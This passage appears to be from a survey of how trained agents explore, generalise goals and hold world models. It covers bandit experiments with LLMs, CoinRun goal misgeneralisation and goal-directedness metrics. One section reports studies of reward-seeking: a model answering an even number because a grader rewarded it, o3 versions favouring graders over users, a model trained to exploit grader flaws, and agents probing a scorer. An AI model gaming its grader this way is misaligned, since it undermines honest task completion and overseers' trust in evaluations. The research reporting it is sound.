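This is decent evidence that training produced something like a running tally. The translation alone would not show it, because an untrained network's memory often matched the optimal record about as closely as a trained one's. Even a random network tends to end up in a different state after each history. The stronger evidence is that the translated states also led to equally good choices.

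The result arises because training raises the network's average reward over games drawn from some distribution. The policy with the highest possible average is, by definition, the best policy for an agent whose prior is that distribution. A large enough network trained to completion should therefore behave as if it had that prior. Networks given only the last few pulls did much worse on some tasks.

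For the same reason, the result holds only for the training distribution. In one of the tasks, the first arm gave a reward two thirds of the time on average and the second one third. Suppose a network trained on this task plays a game in which the second arm is better. After one failure on the first arm, it should still estimate a 50% chance of reward from that arm and 33% from the other, so it stays with the first. An agent that began with no view about either arm would estimate 33% and 50%, and switch. The trained network's choice is the best one given its prior, but the prior doesn't match this game, as with AIXI's bad priors.

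An optimal network of this kind also differs from most people. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that it is risk-neutral about its total reward and treats an unfamiliar situation as if the odds were known. With one pull left, it would be indifferent between B and an arm known to pay half the time, whereas people tend to avoid the arm whose odds they don't know. Changing the training made networks sensitive to both risk and missing knowledge.

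### Language models and the arm they never tried

A language model learns mostly from text, so there is no similar reason to expect it to play bandits optimally. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room of coloured buttons and listed every earlier choice and its reward. The model had 50 turns.

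The models were greedy. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. The models tried almost no new buttons after the first ten pulls. Without written reasoning, all three tried only two or three buttons. With twenty buttons, even the largest models left more than half untouched.

The smallest model also tended to copy repeated actions regardless of reward. When Schmied and colleagues gave it made-up histories in which one button appeared over and over, it chose that button in up to 96% of cases, while the largest model did so in only 14%. This frequency bias probably comes from pretraining, where continuing a pattern is often the right prediction.

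In a further test, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Yet after a correct calculation, it chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the button it had calculated to be best only 21% of the time. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

The gap between what the model calculated and what it did is narrower than the name suggests. The greedy button was the one with the highest score among those the model had already tried, so if another button scored higher, the model had never pressed it. In most of these errors, then, the model had calculated that it should try something new and didn't. When a program made it press every button once at the start, it almost matched UCB, so it could use evidence well enough once it had some.

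Arumugam and Griffiths got around the problem by prescribing the exploration strategy. They split Thompson sampling into steps and gave each to a separate model. One keeps a written summary of what is known and how uncertain it is, another proposes a hypothesis consistent with the summary, and a third acts as if the hypothesis were true. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a possible target word. The method still depends on the models performing each step well. In one environment with random events, regret kept growing at a steady rate with GPT-4o, but with the reasoning model o1-mini it matched that of the classic algorithm.

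### What training on bandits fixed, and what it taught

Reinforcement learning reduces greedy behavior. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on bandits, the share of buttons it explored rose by 12 percentage points, and on short repetitive histories it copied the most frequent button 35% of the time instead of 70%. Giving the model a bonus point during training for each new button it tried raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%.

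Chen and colleagues used Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to compare several methods on five-armed bandits. They rewarded one version whenever it chose the arm that UCB would have chosen. They trained it on games of 50 pulls and tested it on 64 games of 300 pulls.

| Policy | Share of pulls on the best arm | Games in which it never pulled the best arm after pull 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 63% | 0% |
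| Qwen trained to match UCB | 86% | 8% |
| UCB | 81% | 3% |
| Always greedy | 72% | 25% |

The trained model beat its teacher, UCB, on average, but abandoned the best arm more often. That comparison is weak because the percentages come from only five games for the trained model and two for UCB. The change from the untrained model is more convincing, because all four trained versions abandoned the best arm in at least one game and the untrained model never did. The trained models also tended to pull the best arm either nearly always or hardly ever, as a greedy player does.

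The model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. In 98% of cases it mentioned a formula like UCB's, but with $\ln(n+1)$ in place of $\ln t$, so an arm's bonus no longer grows while the arm goes unpulled. Under UCB, an arm that did badly in four early pulls has a bonus of 0.54 by pull 104 and 0.60 by pull 300. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.32 until the model pulls that arm again, which may never happen. Late in a game, UCB usually picks the arm with the best average, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitating UCB by being greedy.

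Early abandonment is not always a mistake, since the optimal agent in the first example also gives up on good arms. Abandoning a good arm loses less reward in a game of 50 pulls than in one of 300, and the prompt listed each arm's record but not how many pulls were left. The trained model may satisfy a developer who wants a high average reward, but one who wants to avoid the occasional disastrous game should look at more than average regret.

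Untrained models can get stuck too. In *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B, set to give its most probable answer every time, ignored the best arm throughout the second half of the game in 18 of 20 runs. Making its output much more random prevented this and cut its regret over 500 pulls from 90 to 35. Regret fell to 29 with a method that has the model list several candidate actions and moves gradually from random picks to the highest-scoring ones, compared with 18 for UCB.

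### People and models on two arms and four

Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In random exploration, a person sometimes picks an option unpredictably, without regard to how much there is to learn. In directed exploration, they seek out the option they are most uncertain about. People do both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured the mixture by fitting this formula for the probability of choosing arm $k$:

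$$P(k) \propto \exp\big\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho I_k\,]\big\}.$$

$Q_k$ is the payoff the agent should expect from arm $k$, $S_k$ is the agent's uncertainty about that payoff, and $I_k$ is 1 if the agent chose that arm last time and 0 otherwise. An agent with a low $\beta$ explores randomly a lot, one with a high $\varphi$ does a lot of directed exploration, and one with a high $\rho$ tends to repeat its choices.

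The researchers used existing data from people and gave versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek the same tasks in text. In the easier task, 45 people played 20 games of ten pulls on two arms with fixed average payoffs. People, models and standard algorithms all did well, and their regret differed by about one wrong pull. Without reasoning, the models used more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Reasoning moved most of them towards the human pattern, and OpenAI's o3-mini overshot it.

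The harder task had four arms whose average payoffs drifted over 300 pulls. An arm that was poor at pull 50 might be the best at pull 150, so the agent had to keep checking the other arms. The 31 people had the lowest regret. Models without reasoning fell behind quickly. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to people and beat the standard algorithms. The comparison with the algorithms favors the models, though, because the usual forms of UCB and Thompson sampling are designed for payoffs that don't drift.

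The reasoning models still lacked directed exploration. For Gemini and DeepSeek without built-in reasoning, $\varphi$ was negative even when they were prompted to think out loud, meaning they avoided the arms they knew least about. Built-in reasoning raised $\varphi$, but it remained far below the human level. The models also settled on one arm by about pull 50 and were slow to detect when it got worse, whereas people checked the other arms at a fairly steady rate throughout. The formula comes from research on people and may describe a language model badly, but Zhang and colleagues found that it gave sensible readings for algorithms whose rules they knew.

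### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer models have closed some of these gaps. *CheeseBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7% on tasks adapted from rodent experiments, against a rodent average of 78.9%. Opus solved every trial of a maze that requires remembering which arms have been visited, while the best open-weight model solved 10%. But these tasks test learning and memory more than the choice of what to explore. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models searching for the best point in an unknown environment did worse than simple explore-then-exploit programs on every task and with every budget of tries. A small Qwen model examined in detail often found a local peak early and used most of its remaining tries nearby.

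Most of these tests give the arms neutral labels, but *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that meaningful names bias how models explore. This bias can be rational, because a name can be evidence about an arm. It does harm when the model relies on a misleading name instead of testing the arm.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of what to test from the use of the results. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so this isn't strictly a bandit problem, but it has a known optimal policy, which is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one. On the first press, a red raises a button's probability of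 being biased from 25% to 37.5%, and a green lowers it to about 6%, so pressing the most likely button again is a good test.

The optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. To see where each player lost points, the researchers replaced its final answer with the best answer given its own presses. Any remaining shortfall came from pressing the wrong buttons. More reasoning cut the losses from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut the losses from bad presses by only 3. Several models chose final answers at least as well as people did, given the presses they had made, but every model chose its presses less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one model.

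Extended reasoning had a large effect on GPT-5's presses. Without it, they were almost unrelated to what the model had seen, but with it, the button GPT-5 pressed by the end of the longest games had on average a 61% chance of being the biased one. Lack of effort can't explain the weakness in the open model gpt-oss-20b, which wrote more reasoning about its presses than about its final answers but gained less from it.

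The bandit problem is harder in a laboratory, where the agent is not given a list of arms. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a search for good proteins. Each candidate is a string of four letters, which gives 160,000 possibilities, and only 7% of them work at all. The agent has 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%, and can use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. At the end, it names the candidate it judges best. The table shows results on an artificial landscape, where the best candidate is worth 8.76 and the starting one 6.87, and on GB1, a real protein whose best candidate is also worth 8.76.

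| Agent | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a set number of times. Every model did slightly worse than this rule on the artificial landscape. On GB1, only GPT-6.1 Sol did better, and its margin was uncertain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of re-tests afterwards to suit each landscape, and the models got no such tuning. The models also had no tools, and no memory beyond the record of earlier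 orders and readings in each prompt.

Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek re-tested candidates far too often. On GB1, DeepSeek measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Giving the models a summary of their results or a description of the landscape hardly changed how often any of them re-tested. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the scripted rule and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. They had apparently been re-testing because they ran out of new candidates worth trying.

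Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. It explored about as well as the scripted rule but often chose a winner based on one lucky reading. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns with the last round used to re-test its top candidates, which recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong one. They suspect an agent has to keep checking its leading candidates throughout the search.

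## The CoinRun agent, and what a trained policy aims at

In a bandit problem, the experimenter sets the goal and assumes that training has made the network pursue it. But a policy can earn nearly every available reward in training while pursuing a different goal. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past pits and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Only touching the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the player gets the coin, hits an obstacle or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so there are far too many to memorise.

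### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Once the network could reach the coin reliably, the researchers moved it to a random place in each level without training the network further. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

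Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moves right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in its path. The trained agent's extra 3.6 percentage points may come entirely from its skill at staying alive. In one level it repeatedly jumped against the end wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

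Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent stays capable but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that ran into the first monster would also earn little, but only because it was incompetent. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage, since it uses its skill to bring about outcomes its designers didn't want.

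When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

### Three aims that fit the same training

In the original training levels, touching the coin and reaching the end were the same event. A policy that was optimal for one was optimal for the other, so no amount of further training on those levels could have distinguished the two goals, but levels where the coin and the end are in different places can.

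| Aim | Coin at the end wall | Coin elsewhere | End wall the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Go as far right as possible | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Walks through it |
| What the trained agent did | Runs right | Usually runs to the wall | Walks through it |

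The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and walked through it every time. This is evidence that the policy aimed to go right rather than to reach the wall. But the network's critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. Those estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained on the same reward.

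The table could have more rows, such as one for an agent that wants coins but recognises them only beside an end wall. That agent might also run past a coin in the middle of a level. As with the delivery robot on the back road, a false belief and an unexpected aim can produce the same behaviour.

Sometimes training does not show which aim the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so we can call this a mistake only if we know which one the designer intended.

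Armstrong and colleagues had a program look for reward functions that fitted the training levels but differed on the new ones. It found two, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person then only had to say which of two pictures showed success. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without the person's answer, got it in 65.42%.

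### Whether trained policies pursue reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not generally expect a trained agent to aim at the reward itself. Reward only makes whatever led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious motive to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button.

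Turner argues that selecting for policies that earn reward need not produce policies that want it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people mainly want other things.

This leaves reward-seeking as one possibility among several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that reward-seeking, a patchwork of habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce highly rewarded behaviour. There are still reasons to take reward-seeking seriously. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is a simple goal and that an agent pursuing it needs no extra reasoning to see why it should score well. Turner's essay adds that training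 on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, while a habit useful in mazes is strengthened only in mazes.

Language models also learn about rewards and graders from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. The 2022 essay did not analyse this case. Turner has since said that this prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning alone to produce an agent that would reliably choose reward over doing the task.

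Direct evidence was available by 2026. One evaluation asked a version of an OpenAI model from late in training for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Its written reasoning mentioned the grader, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

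In a blog post on the same research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe how they changed those beliefs and watched what happened to the behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

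$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader likes them, user doesn't}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{user likes them, grader doesn't}).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows users' preferences over graders' has a negative gap. The preferences of graders and users need to conflict because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might use them on the assumption that users like them too.

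The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model showed little preference between authorities that weren't graders, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In another test, where the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise, a late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers also measured a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

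This is good evidence that training on scored tasks can make a policy care about the score, at least in the sense that its choices change with its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. The result also fits Turner's account of how reward works, since training may have strengthened thoughts about graders that the model already had. Outside controlled tests, METR's August 2026 investigation concluded that agents that had misbehaved in an OpenAI evaluation were apparently trying to learn how the scorer worked.

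A model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a grader's approval may behave identically in training while the grader rewards honesty. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that such models can behave in radically different ways once deployed.

### Scoring a mouse for wanting cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

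In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can see the cheese and steps towards it 80% of the time. We measure how goal-directed the mouse is by how much better we can predict its steps by assuming it wants the cheese than by tossing a coin.

A flawless cheese-seeker would never step away from the cheese, so a single wrong step would refute that hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the hypothetical mouse steps towards the cheese with probability

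$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The value that best fits this mouse is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives 80%. The quality of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

A coin toss scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

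| How often the mouse steps towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures how strongly the mouse's steps support the cheese hypothesis over chance. After ten steps by the 80% mouse, the odds typically favour the cheese hypothesis by about 7 to 1. For a mouse that never errs, they are 1,024 to 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the top score, because the cheese predicts its steps just as well.

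If we don't know the agent's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts its behaviour. But if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any policy that never acts at random, like the twitching robot's, gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on what the actions bring about. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

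The situations in which we score the CoinRun agent also matter. On its original training levels, "touch the coin" and "reach the end" would get the same score.

Comparing an agent only with chance is also a weak test for goals, because a simple reflex, such as "turn left at every wall", can beat chance without having any goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared goals with fixed rules that react only to what is directly in front of the agent. On a 20-by-20 grid, they classed a route to the goal's old position as goal-directed with near certainty. They gave a route that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised path only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. Their test can therefore distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one that is lost.

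### What a model could build if it tried

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it isn't pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing a model's result on a whole task with what its skills on the parts would allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{achievable result} - \text{random result}}.$$

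In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but a typical reading was off by around 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always estimated that well. A tower of two random blocks is 15 cm high on average. If the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the real ones 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over random choice where the simulation gained 2 cm.

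Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well short of what it could have built.

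Psychologists measure persistence in people by seeing how long they keep trying to solve anagrams, some of which have no solution. Everitt and colleagues tested persistence in models with a tower that collapsed partway through the task. Apart from the Gemini models, the models most likely to rebuild it were also the most goal-directed on the main tasks. This suggests the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable trait.

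A low score isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality, because the formula doesn't count the effort of measuring. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case stopping early serves another of its aims. By the mail sorter's standard, a model should skip any measurement that takes more effort than its benefit justifies. The score can also be too high. If a model is careless even when estimating a single block, the researchers will underestimate what it could have achieved.

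### Goals and the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score reflects only how well an observer's model fits the system. They first remove the cheese from the grid. Every step is then equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so a mouse searching for it gets the same score as one wandering about.

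Then they add a second mouse. If it sees the first mouse walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether that mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse may be making similar guesses about the second, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Their most general objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The observer has to choose the candidate goals before measuring anything, and there is always a more detailed one.

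They are right that the observer chooses the candidates. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score depends on this choice, and that a low score may only mean nobody thought of the right goal. But the observer doesn't choose how well each candidate predicts. "Reach the wall" and "go right" were both sensible descriptions of the CoinRun agent until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. We could also swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see what the mouse does. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, we don't need to choose between them.

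*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such changes with an examination of the model's internals. Changes to the environment that left the task equally hard made little difference to the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant features that resembled goals did affect it. The researchers also trained probes, which are small programs, to look for information relevant to the goal in the network's internal activity. Probes can help show whether an agent that heads the wrong way has a different aim or a faulty world model. They answer only part of the objection, since researchers still have to decide what to look for.

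### A standard that ignores what the agent believes

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take the goal as given and ask how good each action is. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is actually used. The loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(a, s) = Q^*(s, a^\circ) - Q^*(s, a),$$

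where $a^\circ$ is the best action and $Q^*$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took the given action and then played perfectly.

Suppose the CoinRun agent is jumping against the end wall and the coin is 60 steps behind it. As long as there is time to go back, each jump causes no loss, because a perfect player could still turn round and get the coin. The entire loss comes from the first jump that leaves too little time to reach it.

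Qian and colleagues add up these losses over a whole run and compare the total in use with the average in training. They attribute the difference to changes in the environment, such as a moved coin, and to the limits of what the agent learned from a finite number of training runs. In tests on two small games, changing the environment after training made agents less rational by this measure. Training in more varied environments made them more rational, as it did in CoinRun.

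This standard takes no account of the agent's beliefs. When the delivery robot takes the back road because it overestimates the chance of a blockage, the measure records a loss of two minutes, even though the choice was the best one given that belief. The CoinRun agent also scores badly, even if it is good at running right. Qian and colleagues chose an objective standard because the training of modern systems is largely opaque and behaviour is easier to observe. Such a standard suits someone who has to share a road with the robot, but is less useful for repairing it.

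## What success at many goals proves about an agent's beliefs

When an agent's behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, we can make it less ambiguous by choosing the goals ourselves, provided the agent pursues them well. Planning works out a policy from a goal and the probabilities that govern the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy and the probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out the remaining unknown, the probabilities, from the goals and the policy.

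Their theorem assumes only that an agent reaches many different multi-step goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would. It uses none of the classical axioms of rational choice. Anyone who can see what such an agent chooses for each goal can recover an approximate world model, which here means the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.

### Failure rate and goal depth

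The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, sometimes with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

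A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, along with everything that has happened so far, so we can hand the same agent a new task. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible agent}).$$

If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves it at least 54% of the time.

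### Ten trips down the main road

Suppose the main road is blocked on 20% of trips, independently each time. We don't know this figure and want to find out whether the delivery robot's choices reveal it. We offer the robot two tasks. In the first, it honks, drives down the main road ten times, and succeeds if it meets at most $k$ blockages. In the second, it flashes its lights, makes the same ten trips, and succeeds if it meets more than $k$. There is no time limit for returning to the start between trips. The robot's first action shows which task it has chosen.

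| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ blockages | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | Flash |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | Honk |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | Honk |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to honking at $k = 2$, which is correct only if the chance of a blockage is between about 16% and 26%. With 100 trips, a perfect robot switches at $k = 20$, which narrows the range to 19.6% to 20.6%. The robot never has to make the trips, because the method uses only its first action for each value of $k$. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the complete world model.

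An imperfect robot may switch in slightly the wrong place. At $k = 1$, the best possible success rate is 62%, and honking would succeed at most 38% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 10% must achieve at least 90% of the best rate, or 56%, so it has to flash. With a failure rate of 50%, it needs only 31%, so it may honk and switch one step early.

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the road is blocked 40% of the time, and acts on that belief. It will switch at $k = 4$, so at $k = 3$ it will bet on more than three blockages and succeed at most 12% of the time, when it could have succeeded 88% of the time. Relative to the best possible success rate, that is a failure rate of at least 86%. A robot with a low failure rate on these tasks cannot be acting on a belief so far from the truth.

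### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues proved that the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each try adds two steps to the goal and the first action adds one, so ten tries need a depth of 21. For a true probability of 20%, the largest possible errors are:

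| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13 points | 40 points |
| 101 | 6 points | 18 points |
| 1,001 | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible must still carry accurate information about its environment if it does so on deep enough goals. When the failure rate $\delta$ is low and the goal depth $n$ is large, the error in that information shrinks faster than in this formula, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

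The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the estimate of an agent with a 10% failure rate at depth 101 may be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true value. A delivery robot could pass every test of this kind and still have a poor estimate of how often a bridge collapses.

### Why one-step goals are not enough

If every goal concerns only the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. A robot will take the main road if that road works 90% of the time and the back road 80%, and it will do the same if the figures are 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent for one-step goals reveals nothing about any transition probability. Its choices would also be perfect in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world the probability could be anything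 from 0 to 1. The ten-trip tasks avoid this because the robot has to compare different numbers of blockages on the same road, and the better choice depends on how common blockages are.

An agent that plans far ahead for a single purpose reveals more, but still not much. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered a policy that maximises one reward, always acts the same way in the same state, and has no memory. For an observer who starts with no idea what the environment is like, learning that this policy is optimal provides exactly

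$$(\text{number of states}) \times \log_2(\text{number of actions})$$

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The formula holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. In almost every environment, exactly one action is right in each state, and the policy identifies it. With 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The variety of goals therefore matters as much as the planning.

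### Agents that broke the theorem's assumption

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps taken at random, and then questioned them using a simplified version of the method. The agents failed completely at some goals at every amount of training and every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked fairly well. The table shows its average error in percentage points.

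| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 600 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error, but giving the agents more experience did. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own ignorance, which further questioning can't remove.

This experiment is decent evidence that, in a small environment, good average performance is enough for the method to recover an agent's world model. It is not evidence that training creates world models, because the researchers gave each agent an explicit model, estimated from its experience, and had it plan with that model.

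### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that see everything and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that acts at random can hide what it knows. In the ten-trip tasks, exactly one of the two outcomes must occur, so a robot that picks one by tossing a coin and then makes its trips succeeds half the time. That is always at least half as often as the best agent, so a robot with a permitted failure rate of 50% could toss a coin for every $k$ and reveal nothing. Cifuentes proved that below 50%, the agent must favour the better task whenever the gap between the two is large enough. We can then look for the $k$ at which the task it favours changes. The estimate is less precise than for an agent that never randomises, but it still improves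 with depth.

Cifuentes also made the goals much simpler for agents that don't randomise. "At most two blockages in ten trips" covers 56 different orders of events. In his version, the robot chooses, for example, between meeting a blockage on its next trip and having $k$ clear trips in a row. If the chance of a blockage is 20%, a perfect robot prefers the clear run up to $k = 7$ and the blockage from $k = 8$. This switch alone shows that the chance is between about 19% and 20%. The proof again requires a failure rate below 50%, but the agent has to be good at far fewer kinds of goal.

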